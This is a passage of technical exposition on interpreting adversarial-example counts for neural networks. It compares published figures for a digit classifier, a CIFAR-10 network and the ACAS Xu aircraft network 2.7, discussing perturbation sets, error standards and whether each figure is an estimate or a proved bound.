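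The value of protection also depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet network with one trained to resist attacks, which was less accurate on ordinary images. If all errors are equally bad, the defended network is the better choice only when at least about 7.1 per cent of inputs come from an attacker. This calculation uses the two networks' accuracy with and without an attack, not the number of adversarial inputs around each image.

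### Three published figures

To interpret a count, we need to know how large the perturbation set is, what qualifies as an error, how far the perturbed inputs are from the original, and what kind of figure the count is. The table gives these for three published results.

| | Digit network | Large CIFAR-10 network | ACAS Xu network 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 16.8 million | $10^{573}$ | 2.35% to 5.22% |
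| Set | 75 million images | about $10^{2147}$ images | a range of flight situations |
| Share of the set | 22% | $10^{-1574}$ for one region | as published |
| Standard for an error | label of the original | label of the original | a written requirement |
| Distance | exactly 5 flips | at most 2 brightness levels | does not apply |
| Kind of figure | estimate, averaged over 30 images | proved lower bound, median of 36 regions | two bounds, each with 99% confidence |

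The digit network's 16.8 million errors are informative mainly because they make up 22 per cent of a set of known size. The 11 per cent share within two flips is stronger evidence of brittleness, because so few flips are unlikely to change the correct label. Both shares are estimates, and the averages may include images that the network misclassified before any flips. If 3 of the 30 images were misclassified in this way, they could account for up to 10 of the 22 percentage points.

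The $10^{573}$ images in the typical CIFAR-10 region are almost certainly real errors. Each colour value differs from the original by at most two brightness levels, and a change that small should not turn one recognisable object into another. The proof shows that the network fails throughout a connected region close to the original, which is a real defect, but not that it fails often, because the region is a negligible part of the set and the density of errors across the whole set is unknown. The $10^{573}$ figure also comes only from images on which the attacks succeeded.

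The figure for the aircraft network is already a percentage, with a lower bound of 2.35 per cent. Marzari and colleagues also convert this bound into a count of at least 23,547 violations by assuming that inputs have three decimal places. That count is 2.35 per cent of $1{,}001^2$, the number of points on a grid with two inputs, but the network has five. If each of the five inputs could take 1,001 values, the same percentage would give about 24 trillion violations, a billion times as many.

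Of the three results, this one has the clearest standard for an error. The requirement specifies, for every situation it covers, what the network must not do, so no case is ambiguous and an ideal network would have a violation rate of zero. A verifier has proved that another network in the same collection, 3.3, has a rate of zero. Network 2.7's rate of at least 2.35 per cent is therefore good evidence of a defect, although the chance of a violation in flight depends on how often aircraft meet the situations in which the network fails.
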